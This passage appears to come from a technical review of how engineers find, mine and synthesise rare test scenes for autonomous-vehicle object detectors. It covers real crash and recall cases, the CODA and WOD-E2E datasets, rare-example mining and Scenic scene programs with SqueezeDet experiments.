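| Light source | None, number of lamps | The street lamp beside the van is out, so only the headlights reach her |
| Medium | More, particles | Spray from the road scatters the headlight beam and lowers her contrast |
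| Single object | Less, reflectance | Her black coat returns little light to the camera or the LiDAR |
| Several objects | Less, distance | She stands so close to the van that the two outlines merge |
| Optics | As well as, light path | A raindrop on the lens adds a bright smear next to her |
| Electronics | More, exposure time | The camera's long exposure at night blurs her as she moves |
| Algorithm | Less, number of boxes | The clean-up step deletes her box because it overlaps another person's |

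Each row can be turned into a test scene with an obvious control. For the first row, engineers can record the same person behind the same van with the lamp on and then off. If misses increase only when the lamp is off, the lighting matters, because the layout hasn't changed. The last row needs a different scene, with a second pedestrian partly in front of the first. An engineer who thinks only about weather and strange objects would probably not list this case, since it involves two ordinary people on an ordinary street.

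The guide words are less helpful with combinations. A pedestrian's black coat may be harmless under a working lamp, and a failed lamp may be harmless if she wears white. A black coat and a failed lamp together make her almost invisible. With seven parts, six properties per part and eight guide words, the team has 336 single deviations but 56,280 pairs. It can't discuss them all in a meeting, so it needs a systematic way to choose among them.

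CV-HAZOP also treats the algorithm in general terms. Analysts can ask what happens if the software returns too few boxes, but without the training data or test results they cannot know that a particular network has learned to expect pedestrians on pavements and loses confidence when one stands in a flower bed. Like the taxonomies, the checklist does not record how often each case occurs, so a failed street lamp and a solar eclipse may each take up one line.

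### Failures on the road

Field records have a clear advantage over both kinds of list because nobody has to argue that the situations in them could happen. But a crash or recall report usually concerns a whole driving system, so engineers have to work out whether the detector contributed to the failure.

The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark, multi-lane road, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later labelled her a bicycle for a time. After each change of label, the software discarded her earlier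 positions when it calculated her path, so it did not predict that she was crossing. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and criticised Uber's management of safety. The software's faults lay in classification, prediction and planning, not in detection itself. The obvious test scene is a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road far from a crossing. The scene's length matters as much as its contents. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and first detected the pedestrian roughly 110 metres away, but the nuScenes protocol scores pedestrians only within 40 metres, so it would have begun scoring her about two seconds before the impact. The test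 would also need to count how often the label changes from frame to frame, which average precision doesn't measure.

More recent cases come mainly from recalls. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update. The manufacturer describes the defect on a form that also has a field for the cause. Waymo and Zoox, the two robotaxi companies in these cases, often left that field blank, so readers have to rely on the description of the defect and the list of events.

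Waymo's recall over flooded roads involved 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. Waymo's description suggests a planning problem, because the car had detected the water. Perception may also have contributed. Waymo describes the water only as "potentially" too deep, so it is unclear how well the car could judge depth, which is hard to see from the surface.

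A test for this case should show the same road under several depths of water, record the depth in the ground truth, and check whether the car stops. An object detector that returns boxes for cars and people has no natural way to report a flood, so counting its misses would not reveal the problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrows the operational design domain, which ISO 21448 allows as a remedy.

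In the school-bus cases, the cars also detected what they needed to. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on. Waymo had designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, after which they sometimes determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

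The fault was therefore in prediction and planning, and the detector would have passed a test on its own. The right test would be a sequence in which the car has already stopped, the bus keeps its arm out for a minute and another priority vehicle waits behind. Engineers would run it on the old and new releases, because the older software had the courtesy rule but did not behave this way.

One such sequence would probably not be enough. Waymo had updated its fleet by 17 November 2025 and considered its fixes sufficient when it announced the recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into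 whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so they may or may not share the original fault. Either way, a list that includes only the exact sequence behind the first recall is too narrow. It should also vary the number of lanes, the car's direction of approach and how much of the stop arm is visible, and some of these variations do test the detector.

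Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is harder to assign to one stage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In seven events in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributed these to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Engineers can test these explanations separately. They can test recognition by removing the other hazards and checking whether the system reports the signs and cones. For priorities, they can keep the signs and cones in plain view and add a hazard, such as a slow truck, that the car could avoid by entering the closed lane.

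The problem returned in November 2026, when Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes and one over police officers directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The recall over police officers followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to another Reuters report, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026). This case resembles the pedestrian behind the van, except that the car has already seen the person. A test could have an officer signal "stop" and then let a van pass in front of her. The rest of the system should keep the car stopped while the van hides her.

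Two recalls by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, are more directly about detection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox wrote that a car moving at less than half a metre per second might fail to detect a person lying on the ground right beside it. A test for this could place a dummy in different positions and postures on the road next to a car that is about to pull away. Testers could easily leave this scene out, because most detector tests concentrate on objects ahead of a moving car.

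The other Zoox recall concerned smoke. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not yet closed off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out, guided by a Zoox employee. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, Zoox stated that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. News outlets disagree about the city. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, pointed to a garage fire in San Francisco that day, while The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

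The system has to detect smoke, which can also hide other objects, so this case needs two measurements. Engineers could put a fire engine, a hose and a firefighter, but no cones, behind increasingly dense smoke and record when the system reports the smoke and when it stops detecting each object. Once the smoke hides the firefighter from every sensor, only a failure to report the smoke should count as a miss.

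Of all these cases, only the two at Zoox clearly happened because the car didn't detect something, and only the person on the ground is an ordinary object-detection miss. Such misses could still be common, because many may never reach the public record. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then waits for the car to pass, no crash, citation or recall follows. The company might find the miss in its logs, but outsiders wouldn't hear of it. Public records also cover only the places and weather where companies already run their cars, so they are a poor source of cases for a service about to expand into snow.

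### Are emergency scenes edge cases?

On 8 July 2026, after Waymo's recall over construction zones and before Zoox's recall over smoke, NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless systems. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) described a pattern of automated vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a weakness in a system that is working as designed. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The letter does not name any company or cite anyone who had described emergency scenes as edge cases.

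The disagreement is partly about whether to count scenes per car or per fleet. Suppose a car comes across an emergency scene once in 1,000 hours of driving (another invented figure). Its test recordings might contain only a handful. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would come across 30 such scenes every day. Someone collecting training images would then rarely see an emergency scene, while the fleet operator and the local fire service would deal with them routinely.

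How broadly a developer describes a case also matters. Zoox reviewed its records after the June event and reported that it had experienced nothing similar. That is plausible for a fire scene obscured by smoke and not marked by cones, especially with a fleet of about a hundred cars, but much less plausible for emergency scenes in general. Almost any failure looks like a freak event if it is described in enough detail, and a developer who treats it as one may improve how the detector handles smoke but overlook how it handles flares.

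Researchers have added to the confusion by using "corner case" for several things. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*. They searched for "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms of "high-risk scenario", along with "traffic violation" and "dangerous scenario". They describe corner cases in one place as the data with the highest risk and in another as unexpected events. These descriptions don't always cover the same events, since an ambulance at a crash scene can be high-risk without being unexpected.

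Waymo's statements about its November recalls, though not a reply to the letter, show a similar difference in emphasis. The company attributed the closed-lane events to "unusual circumstances" (Reuters's wording) and maintained that its cars do better than comparable human drivers. Both statements could be true while NHTSA is also right that a car must handle a closed lane or a fire scene whenever it meets one. For a test list, an estimate of how often these events occur is more useful than the label "unusual". If emergency scenes are as common as NHTSA believes, they belong in the representative test set as well as the stress test, and a developer shouldn't be able to offset failures there with good results on ordinary streets.

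## Finding rare cases in recorded driving

Engineers who have a list of rare cases can look for them in driving their cars have already recorded. They call this mining. A large log covers millions of miles, so software searches it first and people check the results. Every scene found this way has a real layout and real sensor data.

### Ways to search a log

The simplest search is by label. If annotators have marked every horse in a dataset, a query for "horse" returns them all, but no query can return a category that the annotators didn't use. The nuScenes benchmark merges adults, children and police officers into one pedestrian class, so a query on its classes would not pick out an officer directing traffic. Most recorded driving has no human labels at all, so companies search the labels that their own perception software produces and combine them into rules. For example, a rule that selects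 pedestrians who first appear after dark, within 15 metres of the car and less than 2 metres from a parked vehicle, should return many versions of the pedestrian behind the van.

Similarity search needs no labels. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, converts images and phrases into vectors and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar ones. An engineer can type "overturned truck", or supply a photograph of one, and rank the logged images by how similar their vectors are to the query's. People still have to check the results. *VLM-C4L* (2025) used vision-language models to extract 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from CODA, a dataset of about 10,000 road scenes. The amount of fog is surprising because the original description of CODA lists only clear, cloudy and rainy weather. The models may have labeled haze or overcast skies as fog.

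Running a large vision-language model over a whole log takes a lot of computation. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, describes a method that needs less. People label a small set of ten-second clips by type of traffic conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. A vision-language model trained on those labels then labels many more clips, and a small network learns to predict the model's labels from features that the car's perception software has already computed. But the process only includes clips that onboard data, such as deceleration or the distance to a collision, marks as interesting, so it may never find cases where the detector missed an object without consequences.

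Engineers can also run several detectors on the same log and look for objects on which they disagree. Suppose five detectors give an ordinary car confidence scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, which have a variance of 0.0002. Four of them give a flatbed trailer 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the fifth misses it, which counts as 0. The variance for the trailer is 0.14, or 700 times as large. But detectors may also disagree about common objects that are hard to detect, such as a distant pedestrian with only six LiDAR points.

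A density search picks out objects whose features inside the detector have few close neighbours. A trailer carrying a boat would have hardly any. Schmidt and colleagues' method does much the same for whole images.

### Rare example mining, step by step

Jiang and colleagues used density to choose training data for a LiDAR detector. The steps were:

1. They trained the detector on a tenth of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset, with human labels, and hid the labels of the rest.
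2. They ran it on all the recordings. For each object it reported, they took the part of the detector's internal top-view map inside the box and kept the highest value of each feature.
3. They compressed these values to a vector of ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the objects differ most.
4. They fitted a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates how densely objects are packed around any point in this ten-dimensional space.
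5. They ranked the objects by r = −log p(x), where x is the object's vector and p(x) the estimated density there.
6. Starting from the top, they obtained human labels for each object's whole track, meaning every moment at which it appears, until they had 1,268 tracks. That was about 3 per cent of the tracks with hidden labels.
7. They labelled everything else automatically and retrained the detector.

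The flow in step 4 converts x into another vector z, in a way that it can reverse, and its training makes the z values follow a bell curve. The density of x then follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

The term log p(z) is highest near the centre of the bell curve. The other term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked objects by the disagreement among five detectors that differed only in their random starting values. In one version, they first removed hard objects with their filter on LiDAR points and distance. Rarity is difficult to measure directly, so they used vehicles longer, wider or taller than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones. The table gives their results for different ways of choosing the 3 per cent.

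| Choice of tracks | Large vehicles among them | AP on large vehicles after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 37.8 |
| Random | 2.6% | 35.5 |
| Disagreement | 13.7% | 35.3 |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 47.8 |
| Low density | 30.6% | 48.3 |
| Low density, hard objects removed, better automatic labels | 31.9% | 57.1 |

Choosing by disagreement alone found five times as many large vehicles as choosing at random, yet the detector did no better on them after retraining. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is because most of what it found was hard but not rare. In another experiment that supports this, they used the hidden labels to pick the tracks on which the detector did worst, and AP on large vehicles fell to 34.1.

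The paper's headline gain of 30.97 per cent is a relative increase, from 43.59 to about 57.1, and part of it comes from the better automatic labels. With 6 per cent of the tracks instead of 3, AP on large vehicles reached 61.2, about the same as the 60.2 of a detector trained on all the human labels. AP on all vehicles stayed at around 90.

Choosing test scenes is different, because a test should keep the half-visible pedestrians whom the filter would probably remove. In a separate experiment on pedestrians, Jiang and colleagues lowered the limit from 200 LiDAR points to 10, which might keep some of them in. On the rarest 5 per cent of pedestrians, even the detector trained on all the labels had an AP of only 11.1, against 75.7 on pedestrians overall. The 11.1 should be treated with some caution, because the same kind of density estimate defined "rarest", and some of the rarest vehicles in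 the dataset had wrong labels. A tester should check such objects by hand before counting them as misses.

A more serious obstacle for testers is that the method ranks only objects that the detector finds. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, it produces no box or feature vector for the method to rank. Using five detectors helps only if at least one of them finds the pedestrian.

### CODA

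One way to find rare cases is to start with the raw LiDAR points. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents 1,500 camera images from existing driving datasets, with 5,937 labelled corner cases. An object counted as a corner case if it blocked the car's path or was about to, and was either outside the common classes or an unusual member of one.

Most of the images come from ONCE, a set of a million scenes from Chinese cities. Software removed the ground from each LiDAR scan, grouped the remaining points into clusters and drew a box around each cluster in the camera image. It then discarded boxes that mostly covered background, such as buildings and trees, and boxes that a conventional detector recognised as ordinary traffic. People reviewed the remaining scenes, about a tenth of the total, and kept 1,057, roughly 0.1 per cent of ONCE. From two smaller datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, they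 chose 309 and 134 images by hand, starting from existing labels of uncommon objects.

Annotators gave each corner case a box and one of 34 classes, and two other people checked each annotator's work. More than 90 per cent of the objects fall outside the common classes. Traffic cones, barriers and bollards make up much of the set, while some classes have only a few examples. The annotators didn't label ordinary cars, so a correct box around one would count as a false positive. Precision therefore means little on CODA, and Li and colleagues instead scored detectors by mean average recall (mAR), which averages recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

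| Detector and training data | mAR on its own dataset | mAR on CODA | Recall on CODA at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| RetinaNet, SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 15.5 |

Many boxes fail only at the stricter IoU thresholds, as the last column shows, so the best result, 12.8 per cent, doesn't mean that a detector would overlook 87 per cent of strange objects on the road. SODA10M has labels for just six classes, so a detector trained on it learns to treat a traffic cone as background. On objects from common classes, the same RetinaNet reached 28.7 per cent. The fall is still large, although the change of country and camera probably explains some of it. RetinaNet also returned about four times as many boxes per image as Cascade R-CNN, and its lead disappeared when Li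 and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image.

Earlier collections of real images were smaller or narrower. Li and colleagues list one with 60 scenes of road anomalies and another, Lost and Found, for which people placed objects on the road. BDD-Anomaly has 361 scenes and 4,476 objects, but the objects labeled as anomalies are trains and motorcycles, and most drivers see motorcycles often.

### Later results on CODA

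By 2024, recall on CODA had risen sharply. In *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024) report an mAR of 76.6 per cent on corner cases. Their system, MENOL, first learns to detect objects of any kind from estimated depth and surface direction as well as colour, so it relies less on how familiar classes look. It then labels extra images to train an ordinary detector.

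The 76.6 and the 12.8 are not directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues used a later, larger release of CODA, with about 10,000 images. They started with a detector already trained on 1.7 million labelled images of everyday objects, so traffic cones, for example, were not new to it, and then trained it on 100 of the CODA images. The larger release doesn't seem to be much easier, because ORE, a detector designed to flag unknown objects, scored only about 5 per cent on it, judging by the margin Xiao and colleagues report, compared with 8.3 per cent in 2022. MENOL's result therefore looks like a real advance, but more in training a detector to recognise neglected objects than in detecting objects absent from its training data.

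*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a separate test for vision-language models. It adds written descriptions to 9,768 CODA scenes and uses GPT-4 to grade models' answers against them. When asked to describe an unusual object, GPT-4V scored 56.3 out of 100, Gemini-Pro scored 51.4, and CODA-VLM, which Chen and colleagues trained on the same kind of data, scored 77.7. A red rectangle already marks the object in this task, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would have missed it. When the models had to describe the whole scene without a rectangle, GPT-4V scored highest, at 57.5, and CODA-VLM scored 55.0.

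These models are now old. The review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023, since updated) mentions a system that scored 83 per cent on corner-case perception and 74 per cent on driving suggestions, in connection with a 2024 challenge on these data. Those scores are also for text output. A planner needs the object's location, and a correct sentence about a horse ahead doesn't give a bounding box.

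### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Waymo has searched a much larger driving log for rare cases to use with systems that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. It gives the total as about 12 hours, although those figures multiply to about 22 hours.

Xu and colleagues used rules to find situations such as a cyclist losing control nearby or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. The rules relied on the objects, tracks and predicted movements that Waymo's software had already labelled in the log. One rule covers crossing pedestrians who are hard to see because something hides them or the weather is bad, which fits the pedestrian behind the van. The team also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for unusual objects. People then reviewed the results.

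In a trial on 6,391,012 miles, the automatic stage kept 6,888 miles, and reviewers accepted 30 per cent of those, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. Xu and colleagues present this as the frequency of the events, but it measures the share of miles. At 25 miles an hour, a 20-second segment covers 0.14 miles, so the accepted miles would amount to nearly 15,000 segments, or one for every 430 miles, about 17 hours of driving. The 0.03 per cent figure also combines all the categories and leaves out any events the rules missed, so it cannot give the frequency of a particular case.

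Xu and colleagues checked rarity by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rate scenes from several datasets, and scenes from their own dataset scored highest. This is weak support, because a Gemini model also helped choose some of their scenes, and the ratings don't measure how often such scenes occur.

The dataset's scores measure driving rather than object detection. Trained raters grade three possible paths for the car from 0 to 10, and a system gets the grade of the path it follows closely, with a minimum of 4. A system might get a 10 by slowing down for the van without detecting the pedestrian. To test a detector on these scenes, engineers would have to draw the object boxes themselves.

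### How selection distorts a test

A mined set contains real layouts, but not in the proportions found on real roads. Every corner case in CODA is in the car's way or about to be, while most cones on real roads stand beside a closed lane, out of the car's way. A failure rate measured on CODA therefore needs reweighting before it can estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving.

Choosing scenes by a detector's failures creates a different distortion, because it biases the test against that detector. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 1,000 of the same 10,000 objects, and 500 of those objects are missed by both. If engineers build a test from the 1,000 objects that A missed, A finds none of them and B finds half, although the two are equally good. Retraining A from a different random start would change some of the objects it misses, so the new copy would seem to have improved even if it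 were no better overall. A test built from both detectors' misses treats A and B alike, but it favors any third detector that wasn't used to choose the scenes.

CODA may show this effect. A detector removed from ONCE the ordinary objects it recognised, so the ordinary objects left were mostly ones it had missed or boxed badly. The RetinaNet that scored 12.8 per cent on all of CODA scored 10.2 per cent on the ONCE part. Li and colleagues conclude that their filter produced harder cases. This is plausible, but the ONCE images also differ from the rest in country, camera and mix of objects.

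The filter also misses cases. When Li and colleagues tried it on the KITTI images, which they had chosen by hand, its boxes matched only 44.9 per cent of large corner cases and 23.8 per cent of medium ones at an IoU of 0.5. In ONCE, annotators could add missed objects to the scenes they reviewed, but not to the roughly 900,000 that the software had discarded. A random check of the discarded scenes would help measure how many corner cases were lost, but it would have to be large. If reviewers checked 10,000 and found no corner case, the 3/n bound would still allow up to 270 among the 900,000, a quarter as many as the ONCE part of CODA contains.

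### What 20 examples can show

Even a careful search may return very few examples of a class. Suppose it finds 20 overturned trucks and the detector misses 4 of them, a miss rate m of 20 per cent. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with n = 20 and z = 1.96. This gives (0.296 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or 8 to 42 per cent. The detector might miss one overturned truck in twelve or two in five. With 200 examples and the same miss rate, the interval narrows to between 15 and 26 per cent. If the detector had found all 20 trucks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

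Comparing two versions of a detector on the same 20 trucks is not much easier. The new version might find all four trucks that the old one missed and still find the other 16. If the two versions were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the new one 1 time in 16.

The longer version of *CODA* (2022) splits recall by object size. For small objects of common classes, the detectors trained on SODA10M score 0, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent. These are all multiples of 10, as they would be if there were only one such object, scored at ten IoU thresholds.

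More driving will eventually supply more trucks, but engineers can only find events that their cars have already recorded. They also cannot change a recorded event, which is why *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes real datasets as authentic but short of hazards that a tester can control. If the log contains a single scene of a pedestrian behind a van under a working street lamp, engineers cannot retrieve the same scene with the lamp off.

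## Building rare scenes by program or image editing

Engineers who need a rare scene, such as a pedestrian behind a van with the street lamp off, can build it in a simulator or edit a recorded image. In a simulator, they can place every object and get its exact position as ground truth, but all the sensor data is artificial. An edited image is mostly real, but the engineers have to work out the correct labels after the edit.

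### Describing scenes with a program

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if software scattered 12 cars over a map at random, some would face sideways or backwards and others would intersect. They designed a programming language, also called Scenic, in which a short program describes a family of scenes. The engineer lists the objects and gives each property, such as a car's position, heading, model or colour, either a fixed value or a probability distribution. Each time the program runs, the software draws a value from every distribution, and a simulator renders the scene.

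Engineers can narrow the family of scenes with requirements. A hard requirement, such as the second car facing the camera, must hold in every scene. A soft requirement must hold in at least a chosen share p of the scenes, so the software enforces it in a random share p and ignores it in the rest. If the requirement would hold in a share q of the scenes without enforcement, the final share is p + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, that is 60 per cent, so an engineer who wants exactly half has to set p to 0.375.

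Scenic meets the requirements by rejection sampling, which means it draws a scene, checks it, and draws again if any requirement fails. If 1 in 200 draws is valid, a scene takes 200 draws on average. The programs that Fremont and colleagues tried needed several hundred draws at most, which took a few seconds. Ruling out impossible positions beforehand, such as points too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit, could reduce the number of draws by a factor of three or more. If no scene can satisfy the requirements, Scenic keeps drawing forever.

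### A program that hides one car behind another

Fremont and colleagues wrote this program to produce images in which one car partly hides another. Where two numbers appear in brackets, the software picks a value between them, with every value equally likely.

1. `wiggle = (-10 deg, 10 deg)` draws an angle of up to 10 degrees to either side.
2. `ego = Car with roadDeviation wiggle` creates the car that carries the camera and turns it away from the direction of the road by that angle. The line gives no position, so the software picks a random point on a road.
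3. `c = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` puts a second car somewhere in the camera's view. The word `resample` draws a new angle. Without it, both cars would deviate from the road by the same amount.
4. `leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (1.25, 2.75)` chooses a side at random and a sideways distance of 1.25 to 2.75 metres.
5. `Car beyond c by leftRight @ (4, 10), with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` puts a third car 4 to 10 metres beyond the second along the camera's line of sight, shifted sideways by the distance from line 4.

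The program doesn't control how much of the third car is hidden. Suppose the third car and the one in front of it are both 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long and point straight away from the camera. The nearer car is 20 metres ahead, and the third car is 7 metres beyond it. Shifting the third car 1.25 metres sideways leaves about half of it hidden, while shifting it 2.75 metres leaves all of it visible. Engineers who want to know how much more often a detector misses a car as more of it is hidden therefore have to measure how much of the car is visible in each image.

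Rejection also makes short gaps less common in the finished images than they would be under line 5 alone. If the centres of these two cars were only 4 metres apart, with a shift of 1.25 metres, the cars would overlap and the software would discard the scene.

With a suitable simulator, an engineer could adapt the program to create the scene with the pedestrian behind the van by changing line 3 to place a van at the kerb and line 5 to place a pedestrian.

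### Realistic defaults and how to relax them

The cars stay on the road and do not collide by default, so the program does not have to state these rules. Some of the defaults are built into Scenic, and others are in the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for their simulator, the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The table shows what each default excludes and how an engineer can relax it.

| Default | What it excludes | How to relax it |
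|---|---|---|
| A car stands at a random point on a road | A car on the pavement | Give coordinates or name another region |
| It faces along the road | A van across its lane | `facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection` |
| Objects do not intersect | Two cars in the same space | `with allowCollisions True` |
| Objects are in the camera's view | A car behind the camera | `with requireVisible False` |
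| Objects lie inside the mapped workspace | A car beyond the edge of the map | Enlarge the workspace in the library |

Relaxing one default at a time shows which departure from normal traffic causes a problem. An engineer could render 500 scenes with the van parallel to the road and 500 more with only its heading changed. In the second set, the van is sideways but still on the road and clear of other objects, so any additional misses come from its orientation or from the objects it now blocks from view.

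Lifting the ban on intersecting objects, by contrast, lets two intact cars occupy the same space, which no real sensor could record. A crash scene needs models of damaged vehicles instead, so the engineer should leave the ban in place.

The visibility rule checks distance and viewing angle but ignores objects that block the view, so a pedestrian completely hidden by a van still counts as visible. The engineer has to remove such pedestrians from the ground truth separately.

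These defaults make a layout plausible but not representative. A random point on the map is as likely to fall on a quiet lane as on an equal area of busy road. Fremont and colleagues also chose each of 13 car models equally often, though they based the default colours on statistics for real cars. A miss rate from such scenes needs reweighting before it can apply to real driving.

### The SqueezeDet experiments

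Fremont and colleagues tried Scenic on SqueezeDet, a compact camera detector now long out of date. They trained it on 4,000 images from a game, showing one to four cars in ordinary positions, then tested it on new images from the same game.

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix of times and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

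Precision was almost 13 percentage points lower on rainy nights than on bright days, but recall was only 1.5 points lower. The detector therefore missed few additional cars on rainy nights, and its main problem was extra or badly placed boxes. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights, since rain was less likely than sunshine under their default settings.

In the second experiment, they used the program with the hidden car. They first trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from a set that other researchers had made by letting the game's software drive around at random. Then they replaced 250 of these images (5 per cent) with images of overlapping cars and trained SqueezeDet again. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

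| Training images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars | Precision, original set | Recall, original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 62.8 ± 6.1% | 65.7 ± 4.0% | 72.9 ± 3.7% | 37.1 ± 2.1% |
| 5% replaced | 68.9 ± 3.2% | 67.3 ± 2.4% | 73.1 ± 2.3% | 37.0 ± 1.6% |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about 6 points, and performance on the original kind of image stayed the same. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the gain in precision is about 2.5 times its standard error and probably real. The gain in recall is only about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the detector missed fewer cars. The new training images and the test images came from the same program, so the detector may have improved on this kind of overlap without improving on, say, a cyclist behind a bus.

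The third experiment started from an image in which SqueezeDet reported three cars instead of one, seen from behind at a slight angle. Precision on that image was 33.3 per cent and recall was 100 per cent. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and rendered 150 images from each program. If precision rises a lot when a feature is varied, its original value probably contributed to the failure.

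| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| Small changes in position and direction | 62.8% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, at the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |
| Position, but still close and at the same angle | 52.4% |

Changing the car's model and colour helped most, and changing the background helped least. When the car's position already varied, varying the viewing angle too raised precision from 58.9 to 67.5 per cent, while keeping the car close to the camera lowered it from 58.9 to 52.4 per cent. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed to the detector's error. The model mattered less when the car was close, where varying it raised precision only from 53.1 to 58.6 per cent.

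They then replaced a tenth of the original training images with images of close cars. Precision on ordinary scenes rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, but recall fell slightly, from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent, so the fix for false alarms may have added a few misses. Replacing the same number of images with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image instead lowered precision to 78.7 per cent.

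### Extracting failure rules automatically

Choosing which features to vary takes time and some luck. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, again with SqueezeDet and the same game. They wrote four Scenic programs for difficult traffic situations. From each, they rendered 950 images to look for rules and another 950 to check them. They labelled each image correct or incorrect and recorded its features, such as the time of day and each car's model and distance.

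One method Kim and colleagues used was a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images by the feature that best separates those the detector got right from those it got wrong. Another, called anchors, starts from a single image and searches for a short list of conditions that nearly always lead to the same result. They added the resulting failure rules to the original programs and rendered 500 new images from each revised program.

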